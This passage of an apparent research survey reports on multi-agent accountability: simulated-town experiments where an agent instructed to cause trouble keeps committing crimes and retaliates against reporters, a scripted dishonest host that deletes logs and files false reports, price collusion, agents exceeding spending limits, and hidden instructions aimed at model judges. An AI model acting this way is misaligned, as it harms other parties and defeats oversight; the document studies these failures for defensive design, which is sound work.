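| Reports proven | 21 (42%) | 36 (92%) |
| Penalties followed by another crime from the same agent | 18 of 21 | 31 of 36 |

The software decided each witness case at random, so the 42 percent does not measure how well agents testify. It used the rates at which police in the Australian state of New South Wales take legal action over similar crimes, which ranged from 6.5 percent for arson to 48.6 percent for intimidation. In the record condition, the software upheld every report that matched a crime, and the three reports that failed did not match any. The researchers therefore built most of the gap between 92 and 42 percent into the experiment, and the informative result is how agents responded to it.

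Towns with proof from the record had less crime in four of the five pairs of runs. Hyland-Wood and colleagues attribute the reduction to agents other than Anchor, whose crimes fell from 28 to 11. But their totals imply that Anchor's crimes also fell, from 126 to 107, which is slightly more than half of the total reduction. With so few runs, either change could be due to chance. Agents in one condition were also told in their prompts that a reported crime "is always proven", and agents in the other that it "may be proven". This difference in wording could have influenced them as much as the record did.

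Penalties had no visible effect on the agents that received them. After a penalty, the median time to the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour, so an offender typically committed another crime on its next turn. Eight penalties were followed by no further crime, but seven of those came in the last two hours of a run, when little time remained to offend. Anchor received 54 of the 57 penalties.

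### Why crime still paid

Becker's condition for deterrence helps to explain this. Intimidation earned 80 points, and a proven report cost the offender 210. Since victims and witnesses reported about one crime in three, the expected penalty with certain proof was

0.33 × 1 × 210 ≈ 69

With witnesses, who succeeded 48.6 percent of the time for intimidation, it was

0.33 × 0.486 × 210 ≈ 34

An offender could therefore expect to gain about 11 points per crime with the record and 46 with witnesses. Crime would have been unprofitable if agents had reported more than 38 percent of crimes (80/210) with certain proof, or more than 78 percent with witnesses. At the actual reporting rate and with certain proof, a penalty above about 242 points would also have made crime unprofitable.

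The third study therefore leaves open whether penalties can deter AI agents, because even an agent that weighed its gains and losses perfectly would have continued. Anchor probably was not weighing them, though, because in its reasoning it treated being reported as more of the conflict that its role called for. In the second study, turning off the effects of Influence reduced crime in only three of six pairs of runs, so the reward was probably not the main motive. A larger penalty might also have failed, but the researchers did not test one.

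Whoever wrote Anchor's instructions could have stopped most of the crime by changing them. But the penalties only took points from the agent and did not affect anyone who controlled its instructions. Hyland-Wood and colleagues suggest that courts, contracts and regulation can still act on an agent's owner, using the record as evidence.

### Reprisals against reporters

Agents that reported crimes became targets. In the second study, after reports were proven, offenders committed 28 crimes against the reporting agents in the witness condition and 33 in the record condition, although 25 of those 33 came from a single run. In the third study, the corresponding counts were 15 and 17.

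Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe this as retribution, but Anchor might have attacked some of the same victims again even if they had not reported it. The researchers do not give the attack rate for comparable victims that did not report. Still, a system that relies on victims' reports exposes them to reprisal, and fear of reprisal could deter complaints much as the fee did in the marketplace court. A shared record may increase the danger if complaints are signed and the accused can read them.

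A program could have reported the crimes instead, since in the record condition every crime was already in the record as a signed entry. Reporting all of them would have raised the expected penalty to 210, far above the gain of 80, and left offenders with no victim to blame. But software that can recognize a crime from its entry could usually block it. Deterrence is most useful for breaches that become clear only later, such as a missed delivery, and these often need a victim's report.

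### A dishonest host

In the first three studies, one honest program kept the record and judged every report. Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary central log could have done the same job. Their fourth study tested what happened without an honest record keeper.

The researchers divided the ten agents among three organizations. Organization C had Anchor and three others, while A and B had three agents each. Crimes could be both refused and punished. In the central version, C hosted the platform, so it ran the check on forbidden actions, kept the only log and judged every report.

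In half of the central runs, C skipped the check for its own agents, deleted their crimes from the log, and every four hours filed a false report of intimidation against a random agent from A or B. C's agents did not choose to cheat; a script did this to simulate a dishonest operator.

In the shared version, each organization checked the signed entries on its own computer, called a node. An action took effect only if the nodes of both other organizations admitted it. A report was proven only if the crime had a signed entry that every organization except the accused agent's had admitted. C attempted the same cheats in half of these runs too.

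| Five runs per condition | Crimes | Attempted crimes refused | False reports upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central platform, honest host | 0 | 69 | None filed |
| Central platform, dishonest host | 71 | 6 | 55 of 55 |
| Shared record, nobody cheats | 0 | 88 | None filed |
| Shared record, C cheats | 0 | 129 | 0 of 55 |

Anchor committed all 71 crimes under the dishonest host, 39 of them against agents of its own organization. Agents filed 42 complaints, including 15 from C's own side, and the host upheld none. Each of the 55 false reports led to a penalty for an innocent agent. With the shared record, C's node approved 79 attempted crimes by its own agents, but the nodes of A and B rejected all of them.

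Hyland-Wood and colleagues had designed the rules to produce these results and treated them as checks that the experiment worked. They were less sure how the agents would respond to a dishonest host. They expected agents from A and B to give up on reporting or to strike back, but the agents did neither. Complaints from A and B rose from 3 on the first day to 24 on the second, as crimes against them rose from 11 to 21. Their agents tried to attack C's agents about as often as under an honest host, and nobody proposed removing any of C's agents.

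The researchers conclude that current agents cannot be relied on to notice a dishonest host. But every agent was told in its prompt that the platform refused crimes and that the record would prove any reported crime, which was false in this condition. The agents had good reason to believe their instructions and only two days to learn otherwise. The result suggests that owners take a risk when they copy a platform's description of itself into their agents' prompts.

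The study also left out an option between a fully trusted host and a fully shared record, in which C keeps the log and outside witnesses hold its root hashes. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) describes a coordinator of this kind. The coordinator is a trusted service in simple systems, but participants' signatures, linked hashes and outside copies of those hashes make it harder for it to alter history unnoticed. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that a log inside the operator's own systems still requires trust in the operator.

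With witnesses, C would have risked discovery if it deleted records of its agents' crimes from the log. If reports also required an entry signed by the accused agent, C could not have invented the evidence for its 55 false reports. C could still have let the crimes happen or never logged them. For a marketplace that mainly needs evidence for later disputes, a witnessed log might be enough, and it would take less work than having every organization check every action.

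### If two organizations collude or one refuses everything

Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested a case with one cheat among three organizations, but their rules also imply what would happen in other cases. If B and C conspire against A, a forbidden action by one of C's agents still needs approval from both A and B, so A can block it. In a group of any size, one honest organization other than the offender's can stop a forbidden action.

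A report accusing one of A's agents goes to B and C. If their word counts as proof, they can convict an innocent agent. The group can prevent this by requiring B and C to produce the entry with the accused agent's signature, which they cannot forge. But this rule also lets an accomplice protect a guilty agent. If one of C's agents committed a crime, B could deny having admitted the entry, and the report would fail even though A had a signed copy.

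Now suppose C refuses every action by the agents of A and B. Those agents can do nothing, because each of their actions needs C's approval. C's agents carry on, because A and B still approve their lawful actions. A and B can refuse C's actions in return, but then no agent in the town can act. Since all three apply the same public rules to the same entries, A and B could prove that C's refusals were wrong, but they would still need a rule that let them override or expel C.

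A broken computer would block an action just as a hostile refusal would. If each node works 99 percent of the time and failures are independent, an action that needs two other nodes goes ahead 98 percent of the time. With 20 organizations, an action needs 19 other nodes and goes ahead 83 percent of the time. With 100 organizations, it goes ahead 37 percent of the time.

A group could relax the rule and require approval from only k of the other n − 1 organizations. An offender then needs k accomplices, while n − k refusals can block an honest action. With n = 10 and k = 6, six accomplices could let a crime through, and four organizations could stop all of a member's work. Lowering k makes obstruction harder and crime easier. In a group of three, the only option short of unanimity is k = 1, which lets any two organizations approve each other's crimes.

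*Right to History* gives one third as the classical limit on faulty members in systems that must agree on a common history. Under that limit, fewer than a third of members may be faulty, so a group needs at least four members to safely tolerate one faulty member.

### How far the town results reach

All of the runs used the same Grok model, and each condition had only three to five runs, too few for the researchers to apply significance tests. In the third study, Anchor, an agent instructed to cause trouble, committed 86 percent of the crimes, so the study mainly tested deterrence on one agent. Most of the crimes were intimidation, the mildest of the four types.

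The researchers also have an interest in the outcome, because two of the three designed the CoordX protocol and all three designed its rule system. They registered their hypotheses before each study, reported every run and published their code and data, which makes selective reporting unlikely. But they still chose which alternatives to compare, and they left out a witnessed log.

No agent could attack the protocol itself. The agents could only call tools within the town, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into real computer systems. Hyland-Wood and colleagues say they have completed a formal analysis and an internal security audit, but have not published either. They plan an external audit before releasing the protocol.

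They did not measure how much useful work a stricter set of rules would prevent. As a rough guide, they cite CaMeL, a security system for single agents. Agents completed 77 percent of the tasks on a benchmark with CaMeL and 84 percent without it. The rules also can't filter permitted messages by meaning, so agents could still mislead one another or plot against a third through the ordinary messaging tool.

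### The privacy cost of shared copies

A record that every organization can check can expose business information to competitors. The café's orders, for example, could reveal its suppliers, prices and sales volumes. Sellers might also use the same entries to keep prices high, as Anthropic's pricing agents did with a public list.

CoordX can encrypt parts of a record so that only chosen parties can read them, but the other parties then cannot confirm that those entries follow the rules. If an action requires approval from a party that cannot read the entry, that party must either approve it without seeing the entry or hold it up. The computers that relay entries can still see who exchanges them with whom, and when. An expelled member loses access to new entries but keeps everything it has already received.

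One solution is to keep sensitive data off the shared record and store only its hash there, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* recommends. But a plain hash can reveal a simple value. There are only about 10,000 prices between $1 and $100, so a rival could hash each one and look for a match. Appending a long random number to the price before hashing it prevents this. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) encrypts each event by default and lets the operator disclose individual events, so the café could disclose one order in a dispute without revealing the rest.

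Deleting old data is harder. *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps their hashes, so the chain still passes its checks. This works when one operator holds the log, but in a shared record the café cannot make sure that the roaster erases its copy.

The simplest protection is to record less. Zhao recommends that a second writer keep only the fields the rule needs. For a rule about late coffee, those might be the delivery date and a signed receipt, but not the price the café pays the roaster.

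## How a verdict about an agent can be made checkable

In the simulated town, a crime was an entry in the record, so the record was enough to prove it. The record alone usually can't settle a commercial dispute. Suppose the café pays a research agent $200 in advance for a market report on coffee prices in five countries, due at noon on 1 June. The agent agrees to refund $2 for every hour of delay. The report arrives at 3 p.m. on 2 June. The café finds it shallow and wants all its money back, but the agent's owner insists that the work is fine.

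Anyone who knows the delivery time can calculate that the market report was 27 hours late and that the seller owes $54, but no such calculation can show that the report was bad. There are five main ways to reach a verdict, and the café and the seller can check some much more fully than others.

| Method | What a skeptic can check | What a skeptic must still trust | Cost | Disputes it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
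| Apply a fixed rule to signed data | The whole calculation | That the data are true | Almost nothing | Deadlines, amounts, file formats |
| Have another party repeat the work | Whether the results match | That somebody repeats it in time, from the right inputs | Up to the price of the original work | Calculations, tests of software |
| Prove which program ran | That the promised program produced the output | The chip's maker or the proof system | Extra computing or special hardware | Suspected use of a cheaper model |
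| Let a model judge published evidence | What the judge saw and the reasons it gave | The model and whoever chose it | Usually less than a person's time | Small disputes over quality |
| Let jurors vote with money at stake | The count and the stakes | That most of the voting power is honest and informed | Jurors' fees and time | Larger disputes over quality or meaning |

### Computing that the work was late

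A fixed rule gives reliable verdicts only if its data is reliable. The seller could falsify its own log and the café could delay signing a receipt, so a file server run by the marketplace would be a better source for the delivery time. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for agents that configure computer networks. A separate broker queries the equipment and issues records that nothing the agent writes can create or alter. Fixed checks on those records determine whether the job is complete.

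The rule also computes lateness without assigning blame. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) separates the question of whether an agent performed from the question of who caused a failure. If the café had sent its list of suppliers a day late, the seller could fairly object to the $54, unless the contract also had a rule for a late list.

Somebody also has to apply the rule. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested this with ERC-8183, a draft standard for holding a buyer's money on the Ethereum blockchain until an evaluator approves the work. The task was to compute a document's hash, which has one right answer. An evaluator that could decide as it chose released payment for all 12 wrong answers and only 8 of 16 right ones. Replacing its opinion with a fixed check stopped every wrong payment, but half of the right answers still went unpaid because the evaluator controlled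 whether the check ran. Once sellers could start the check themselves, they were paid for all 16 right answers. Sun and colleagues set up the evaluators' failures deliberately, so the figures show what each design permits, not how often evaluators misbehave.

### Repeating the work or proving which program did it

The market report contains average prices, which another agent can recompute from the same data. *AgentCity* (2026) proposes a constitution under which some work is accepted if enough repeated runs agree. To save money, a marketplace can accept results by default and repeat the work only if somebody challenges it within a set time. Buyers must then trust that somebody competent is checking the results, but few people would bother to do so for a $200 job that isn't theirs.

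Running the agent again doesn't work as a check on the written analysis. Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, notes that commercially hosted models do not return identical output even with their randomness turned off, partly because of hardware rounding and unannounced updates. A different market report on the second run therefore does not show that the first was wrong.

The café may instead suspect that the seller charged for a leading model and used a cheap one. A zero-knowledge proof can show mathematically that a particular computation produced the output, without revealing its private inputs. Trusted hardware provides similar evidence through a chip that signs a statement identifying the program it ran. Sun and colleagues point out that producing such evidence can take so much time and money that an honest seller can't get its work accepted by the deadline. The promised model may also have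 run and still written a bad market report, so proof of which program ran is enough to show that the work meets the contract only if the contract required nothing else.

### Checking a market report claim by claim

Some complaints about quality are really complaints about facts, which are easier to check. In Kadaboina's protocol, Pramana, an agent labels each important claim as one of four types, and each type has its own check.

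| Type of claim | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | "Exports fell 8 percent in April" | Fetch the source record and compare the figure |
| Citation | A quotation from a ministry's forecast | Fetch the document, confirm that it is unchanged and find the quotation |
| Inference | "Stocks are low, so prices will rise" | Replay the reasoning from its stated premises |
| Analogy | "This season resembles the last drought" | Recompute the similarity to the earlier case |

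The result of a check is "verified", "rejected" or "unverifiable". Checking a measurement or citation doesn't require a model's opinion, but checking an inference or analogy may. When it does, an auditor can repeat the check but may get a different answer.

Pramana could expose an invented quotation in the market report. But if the seller cites a web page it controls, a false figure will pass. The report could also pass every check while leaving out the failed harvest that mattered most to the café. Kadaboina acknowledges that the protocol verifies the record of a judgment, not whether the judgment is right.

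Kadaboina tested the protocol's design and software. A program that explores every possible sequence of steps checked 38,563 states of small versions of the protocol and found no violations, and the software passed 84 tests. These results show that the parts work as specified. Kadaboina leaves a trial in a regulated industry to later work, so there is no evidence yet on whether Pramana settles real disputes.

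### Asking a model whether the work was good

A marketplace can have a model judge a dispute from the contract, the market report and both sides' arguments, then publish all of these with the verdict. A café involved in the dispute could then check whether the judge had overlooked any of the evidence, and could ask another model the same question.

Sun and colleagues had 14 models judge 120 answers that people had already rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They counted the 48 answers rated 3 or 4 as good and the other 72 as poor. The errors shifted across four models from the Qwen family.

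| Judge | Poor answers approved (of 72) | Good answers not approved (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 57 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 28 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 19 | 19 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 16 | 25 |

The larger models were stricter, which helped buyers and hurt honest sellers. Total mistakes fell from 61 to 38 across the first three models, but Qwen3.6 Plus made 41. Most of the 14 models were small, so these figures are weak evidence about the best judges available. People may also reasonably disagree about whether an answer deserves a 2 or a 3.

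Judges sometimes failed to give a usable verdict. GLM-5.3 failed in 39 of 120 cases, nearly always because it reached its length limit first. Under ERC-8183, the buyer gets a refund if the evaluator gives no verdict by the deadline, so the seller loses. Sun and colleagues then made the software that read the judges' responses more tolerant of untidy formatting. Across 1,920 settlements, this turned 91 expired cases into verdicts, although the judges' responses had not changed. Sellers won 67 of these cases, including 40 where their answers were poor.

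Model judges also have known biases. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan list a preference for longer answers, for answers in a certain position and for the judge's own output. Kadaboina cites research in which judges also favored text from related models, by an even larger margin. If the seller's agent and the judge run on related models, the café has good reason to object. Removing the seller's name may not help, since the judge could still respond to a familiar style. The market report could also contain a hidden instruction for the judge.

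*RAILS* is a specification for settling disputes between agents without relying on a judge's opinion alone. The parties sign a contract that sets the weakest class of evidence sufficient to transfer money. In the café's case, the delivery receipt could settle the $54 at once, while the other $146 might require both a model and a human arbiter.

### Asking people with money at stake

Polymarket, a site where people bet on real-world events, resolves disputed bets through a protocol called UMA. Somebody proposes an outcome and posts a bond. The proposal becomes final unless somebody challenges it in time, in which case the holders of UMA's digital token vote, and those with more tokens have more say. Anyone can check the count, but bettors have to trust that the largest holders are honest and understand the question.

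A vague question remains vague even when a lot of money depends on the answer. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes a market with over $200 million in trades on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Everyone could see what he wore, but people disagreed about whether it was a suit. UMA's voters decided that it was not, and traders complained that a few large holders had too much control. UMA's co-founder denied that anyone had manipulated the vote. Jurors would have the same difficulty deciding whether the café's market report was "thorough".

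A jury can also cost too much for a small dispute. *CyberJurors* (2026) uses online shopping disputes that 17 human jurors decided by majority. Paying each juror even $5 would take $85 of the café's $200. *CyberJurors* therefore tries to reproduce the juries' verdicts with a simulated jury of models.

### How often models agreed with UMA's voters

Wen and colleagues tested whether models could replace UMA's vote. They found 558 disputed events among about 140,000 on Polymarket and used the 259 that had reached a final ruling. They had five models with web search answer every dispute three times each, and they took the majority answer as the verdict.

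| Model | Agreed with UMA's ruling | Gave the same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

A judge can be consistent without being right. GPT-4o Search Preview gave the same answer when asked again more often than GPT-4o did, but it agreed with UMA's rulings less often. Agreeing with UMA isn't the same as being right either, since a model that called Zelenskyy's outfit a suit would be marked wrong because UMA ruled that it wasn't one.

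The agreement rates may also overstate the models' ability. The models searched the web after the disputes had been settled, and the only safeguard was a prompt instruction to ignore anything published after the ruling. Wen and colleagues compare the models with chance, but not with a simple alternative such as the betting price just before the vote, which might have matched most rulings too. Newer models would probably do better, but most of these disputes concerned sports, politics and cryptocurrency, which get plenty of press coverage. Models judging the café's market report would have no news stories about it to consult.

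Better drafting might not prevent such disputes. When Wen and colleagues showed models only the wording of the bets and asked which ones people would later dispute, the best model was right 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

### What extra judges add

Suppose the marketplace appoints five judges who are each right 80 percent of the time, and whose mistakes are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

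10(0.8³ × 0.2²) + 5(0.8⁴ × 0.2) + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

If five judges are each wrong 20 percent of the time and their errors are independent, their majority verdict is wrong only about 6 percent of the time. But if the judges are copies that always make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 20 percent of the time, however many vote.

Most panels fall somewhere in between. For n judges whose errors have correlation ρ, Sun and colleagues give the equivalent number of independent judges as

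n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ at 0.5, five judges are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to just under two. Suppose the judges share a single opinion in half of all cases and judge independently in the rest. Five of them would reach the right verdict 87 percent of the time, and even a thousand would be right at most 90 percent of the time.

Kadaboina cites a study of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. This suggests that models from different companies share mistakes, but the figure can't serve as ρ here, because two judges who are both wrong about a yes-or-no question always agree.

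Small experiments support the warning. Kadaboina had Claude Haiku 4.5 review programs in three separate runs with its randomness turned off. The three verdicts on each program were always identical, so they amounted to one vote. Sun and colleagues paired Qwen3.5 9B with Google's Gemma 4 E4B and required both to approve an answer. Approvals of poor answers fell only from 19 to 17. Gemma never voted against a poor answer that Qwen had approved, and the two were blocked only because Gemma gave no usable verdict. With a third model added, the number fell to 13 when approval had to be unanimous but rose to 34 when a majority was enough.

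Adding judges makes a majority verdict less accurate if each judge is wrong more often than right. Five independent judges who are each right 40 percent of the time reach the right verdict by majority vote only 32 percent of the time. A marketplace should therefore test its judges on cases with known answers before deciding how many to appoint.

### What it costs to buy a verdict

The seller could also bribe the jurors. Suppose it needs t votes, each juror posts a bond b, and a juror who votes falsely loses the bond with probability q. Sun and colleagues show that bribery does not pay if

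b > g/(tq)

where g is what the briber stands to gain. For the café's $200, with three votes needed and an even chance of catching a false vote, each bond must exceed $133. But it is hard to prove that a juror who praised a shallow market report was lying. If the chance of catching a false vote is only 5 percent, the bond must exceed $1,333, and few people would risk that much to judge a $200 dispute.

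A marketplace could instead fine every juror who votes with the minority. It would then not have to prove that anyone lied, but jurors would have a reason to guess what the others will say rather than read the market report. Penalties that apply only to wrongful approvals encourage jurors to reject any work they are unsure about.

### Appealing against a verdict

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to appeal against a model judge in betting markets on questions that no future event will settle, such as which AI model is better at a task. Traders submit evidence along with their bets. The judge accepts or rejects each piece and gives its reasons, and a dispute window then opens. Anyone who thinks the judge was wrong can offer a stake to bid for the right to challenge the decision, and the winning bidder submits a written argument. The same judge then reconsiders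 with access to the full history. The challenger gets the stake back with a small reward if the challenge succeeds, and loses it otherwise.

Suppose the café appeals under these rules for the remaining $146, with a stake of $100 and a reward of $10. If its chance of winning is p, the appeal is worthwhile when the expected gain, 156p, exceeds the expected loss, 100(1 − p), which requires p to be above 39 percent. For a $20 dispute, p would have to exceed 77 percent. As in the simulated marketplace court, victims of small wrongs would often do better to stay silent. Another risk is that a friend of the seller could outbid the café in the auction and then argue the case badly. Hossain and colleagues say that stakes need upper and lower limits to deter frivolous challenges and stop rich participants from dominating.

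Going back to the same judge can correct an error caused by missing evidence. It is less likely to correct a bias, since a judge that favors long answers will probably favor them again. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the judge remains a central point of failure, though they expect better models to make fewer errors. Their theorems about when traders gain by betting honestly and submitting all their evidence assume that the judge filters out bad evidence. They report no experiment with the judge or the appeals.

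An appeal to a person would bring in a more independent view. Reid and colleagues recommend that contracts name the arbitrator, the standard of evidence and a cancellation period, but they warn that this works only at human speed. An appeal can also show that the rule was at fault. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes a hypothetical three-person panel with 72 hours to review an agent's decision to hold up a €340,000 payment. The panel finds that the agent applied the written rule correctly, so the remedy would be to amend the rule rather than punish the agent.

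### Correcting a verdict after publication

A false accusation can do harm before anyone has judged it. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a memory shared by many agents. If a reviewer rejects an entry, the system flags it and stops it from becoming generally trusted, but does not delete it. Up to 31 later reviewers then vote. Twenty acceptances clear the entry and 12 rejections remove it, so a single false accuser can delay an entry but not remove it.

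These thresholds make it easier to remove an entry than to clear it. That is sensible for shared advice that may contain an attack, but harsh on a seller whose income depends on the result. A marketplace that judged sellers could swap the two thresholds. In Jiang and colleagues' simulations, reviewers with correlated errors cleared more harmful entries and also removed more good ones. In live tests with up to 90 agents, none of 12 planted attacks became generally trusted, but these tests covered shared knowledge, not accusations against agents.

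If the marketplace writes its verdicts into a tamper-evident record, it can correct a wrong verdict only by adding a new entry, and a buyer's agent that saved the seller's old score may never see the correction. *RAILS* keeps a settlement provisional until the appeal window closes. A marketplace could likewise wait until a verdict is final before publishing it, but a dishonest agent that completes a thousand jobs a day could cheat seven thousand buyers during a one-week window. Publishing the verdict immediately as "under appeal" would warn buyers if their agents read the status as well as the score.

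### Whether a verdict should follow an agent everywhere

Public verdicts let buyers learn from strangers' experience, and let a good seller take its reputation to a new marketplace. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, built such a track record for agents that forecast events on Polymarket. Each agent publishes a hash of its forecasts before the deadline and reveals the forecasts afterwards, so it cannot change them in between. A fixed rule then scores each one as

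(p − x)²

where p is the probability the agent gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80 percent for an event that happens scores 0.04, and lower is better. Anyone can recompute the scores.

Even these scores depend on somebody's judgment, because Polymarket supplies the outcomes. The score of a forecast about Zelenskyy's suit would be fully checkable, but it would depend on what the token holders consider a suit. Reputation also takes time to build. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that it takes about 350 forecasts to reliably detect an agent whose average score beats the market's by 0.02. Meanwhile, an owner could enter twenty agents and advertise the one that scored best by luck.

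The scores go into a registry that follows ERC-8004, a proposed standard for recording AI agents' identities and reputations on blockchains. The standard has been live on Ethereum since January 2026, but most of the feedback recorded under it is far less reliable. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined three blockchains and found that at least 98.7 percent of the feedback had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. A single entry, costing between $0.0027 and $0.055, was enough to fake a reputation. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that one top rating lifted the median rated agent above a typical threshold for trust. ERC-8004 also has a registry for independent checks of agents' work, but *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) found that it was barely used.

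Honest verdicts can also mislead buyers. Suppose 10 of every 100 market reports are bad, and a judge who is right 80 percent of the time reviews them all. The judge correctly condemns 8 bad reports and wrongly condemns 18 good ones, so 69 percent of the guilty verdicts are false. If the judge reviews only reports that draw complaints, and half of those complaints are justified, the share falls to 20 percent. But one in five condemned sellers would still have a false verdict against them in every marketplace that uses the record.

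The case for publishing a verdict is therefore strongest when others can recompute it. The café's marketplace could safely publish that the market report was 27 hours late, with links to the contract and the receipt. If it also publishes that the report was bad, it should name the judge, link to the evidence and show whether the seller has appealed. Other marketplaces could then decide how much weight to give that judge's opinion instead of copying a score.

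## Tying every agent to a responsible person or company

A ruling against an agent accomplishes little unless it applies to someone who can put things right. In the simulated town, penalties did not visibly change the agents that received them, and had no consequences for whoever wrote those agents' instructions. Most practical proposals are therefore meant to make every agent traceable to an owner.

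The argument for tying every agent to a responsible person or company is that a sanction works only on someone who can respond to it, and that an agent's owner can respond even if the agent doesn't.

### Whether the premises hold

The first premise is true of deterrence, but sanctions have other uses. Suspending a dishonest agent protects its next customer even if the agent learns nothing, and a refund helps the café whether or not the roaster changes its ways. Both still depend on finding the owner, because someone has to pay the refund and an unidentified owner can bring the suspended agent back under a new name.

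The second premise holds for a marketplace even if some agents do respond to penalties, because a deterrent that works only on some agents is unreliable. Reid and colleagues consider treating a new agent like an apprentice, who gains authority as evidence of good work builds up. They warn that the agent would not be accountable in the way a human apprentice is, because nobody can make an AI answer for its mistakes.

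The third premise is the weakest, because an owner can respond only if it knows about the agent and controls the part that went wrong. *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests that most organizations have agents that nobody approved and that directors often don't know about, and argues that directors should find out. Control can also be divided. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) lists users, developers, model providers, tool providers, data providers, blockchain protocols and hosting platforms among those who may be accountable for one agent.

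Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that we can always trace a decision to a particular human, since an agent's parts and instructions change from one request to the next. He still holds the owner ultimately responsible. He argues that whoever receives a recommendation chooses whether to act on it, so if a model recommends cheating the café, the roaster's agent is responsible for taking the advice. But by the same reasoning, the café, which received the roaster's promise, should have protected itself by ordering from a second supplier. Contract law spares buyers that expense by letting them rely on a promise.

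Asking what kind of failure occurred may be more useful. *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents* (2026) points out that a poor proposal, an unauthorized acceptance and a failed delivery need different remedies. If the roaster's agent accepted an order without authority, the roaster should fix the agent's permissions. If the warehouse ran out of coffee, rewriting the agent's prompt would not help.

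An owner may also object that it could not have foreseen what its agent did. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that this defense is weak in negligence law, which requires only the general kind of harm to be foreseeable, not the exact way it happens. Agents have exceeded their instructions in several published incidents, so owners should expect such harm and limit their agents' authority. A company also cannot easily blame its software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

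Strict liability would go further and make owners pay for harm their agents cause, even when the owners had taken reasonable care. Whether to impose it is still an open legal question. It would end arguments about whether an owner could have foreseen the harm, but *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that owners who cannot manage or insure the risk may stop using agents.

### Harm that no single owner caused

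The Air Canada case involved one chatbot and one company. Reid and colleagues describe a harder problem they call diffuse causation, in which many reasonable actions combine to cause harm and no single action is decisive.

Suppose 100 owners each have an agent that books delivery slots at the same port, and the booking system fails if more than 60 agents retry at full speed. One morning 80 do, and the failure costs the port $50,000. No single owner caused the failure in the usual sense, because it would have happened even without that owner's agent. Each agent may also have worked perfectly when its owner tested it alone. Tracing all 80 agents to their owners shows who was involved but doesn't settle how much each owner owes.

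If all 100 owners split the bill, each pays $500, including the 20 whose agents held back. That compensates the port but gives nobody a reason to hold back next time. If only the other 80 pay, each owes $625 and can avoid future charges by slowing its agent down. Charging only those owners requires a limit they knew about beforehand and a record of each agent's requests. It might be simpler to hold the port responsible for setting a limit, since one port can do that more easily than 100 owners can coordinate.

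Reid and colleagues recommend assigning responsibility in advance, for instance to whoever owns the system or approves its use, instead of relying on finding one culprit afterward. A manager can assign responsibility inside a company, but rival owners would have to agree on the assignment in a contract or accept it as a condition of entering a marketplace.

### From an agent's name to its owner

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, describe tools outside an agent that could connect it to an owner and help others respond when it causes harm. They compare these tools to traffic lights and speed cameras, which make roads safer without changing how drivers learn to drive.

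| Tool | What it could do for the café | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Identity binding | Link the roaster's agent to a person or company | Requires somebody to hold private information |
| Agent ID | Distinguish this copy from the roaster's other agents | A thief can steal it |
| Certificate | Confirm which tools the agent can use or how closely people supervise it | The certifier may not have checked |
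| Incident report | Warn investigators that an agent caused harm | False reports can bury real ones |
| Rollback | Cancel a mistaken purchase | Cannot undo physical harm |

Identity binding means checking who owns an agent, then linking that identity to the agent or its actions. The identity need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it for a legal claim, much as internet providers share customer details with criminal investigators.

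A certificate is only as reliable as the organization that issues it. Chan and colleagues recount that TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices, often did no checks, and that one study found certified sites significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from a seal. Certificates for agents could have the same problem if they are easy to buy.

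The link to an owner must also remain when one agent delegates work to another. Suppose the café's purchasing agent may spend $5,000 a month and creates a second agent to buy coffee. Reid and colleagues recommend giving the second agent only the authority its task needs, such as $800 to spend with approved roasters, and checking that authority at every consequential action. Such a check would have stopped the agent that bought servers above its lowered limit.

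Repeated checks also address what security engineers call the confused deputy problem. For example, an agent that isn't allowed to make payments might ask a second agent to make one for it. The second agent is allowed to make payments and assumes the request is legitimate. To prevent this, the second agent must confirm that its own owner authorized the payment.

The link between an agent and a responsible person can break even inside one company. Several people may share the account that an agent uses, or an agent may serve several people without recording whose task it is doing. When an owner shuts down an agent, the agents it created may keep running. Reid and colleagues recommend passing the shutdown order down the chain of agents, capping how many agents can exist at once and giving each a time limit.

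Credentials that expire provide similar protection. If the café withdraws its agent's authority but a seller never receives the notice, a credential that lasts an hour will still stop working within the hour. But short-lived credentials make everyone depend more on the issuer. If the issuer went down for two hours, every agent with a one-hour credential would have to stop, while most agents with one-day credentials could keep working.

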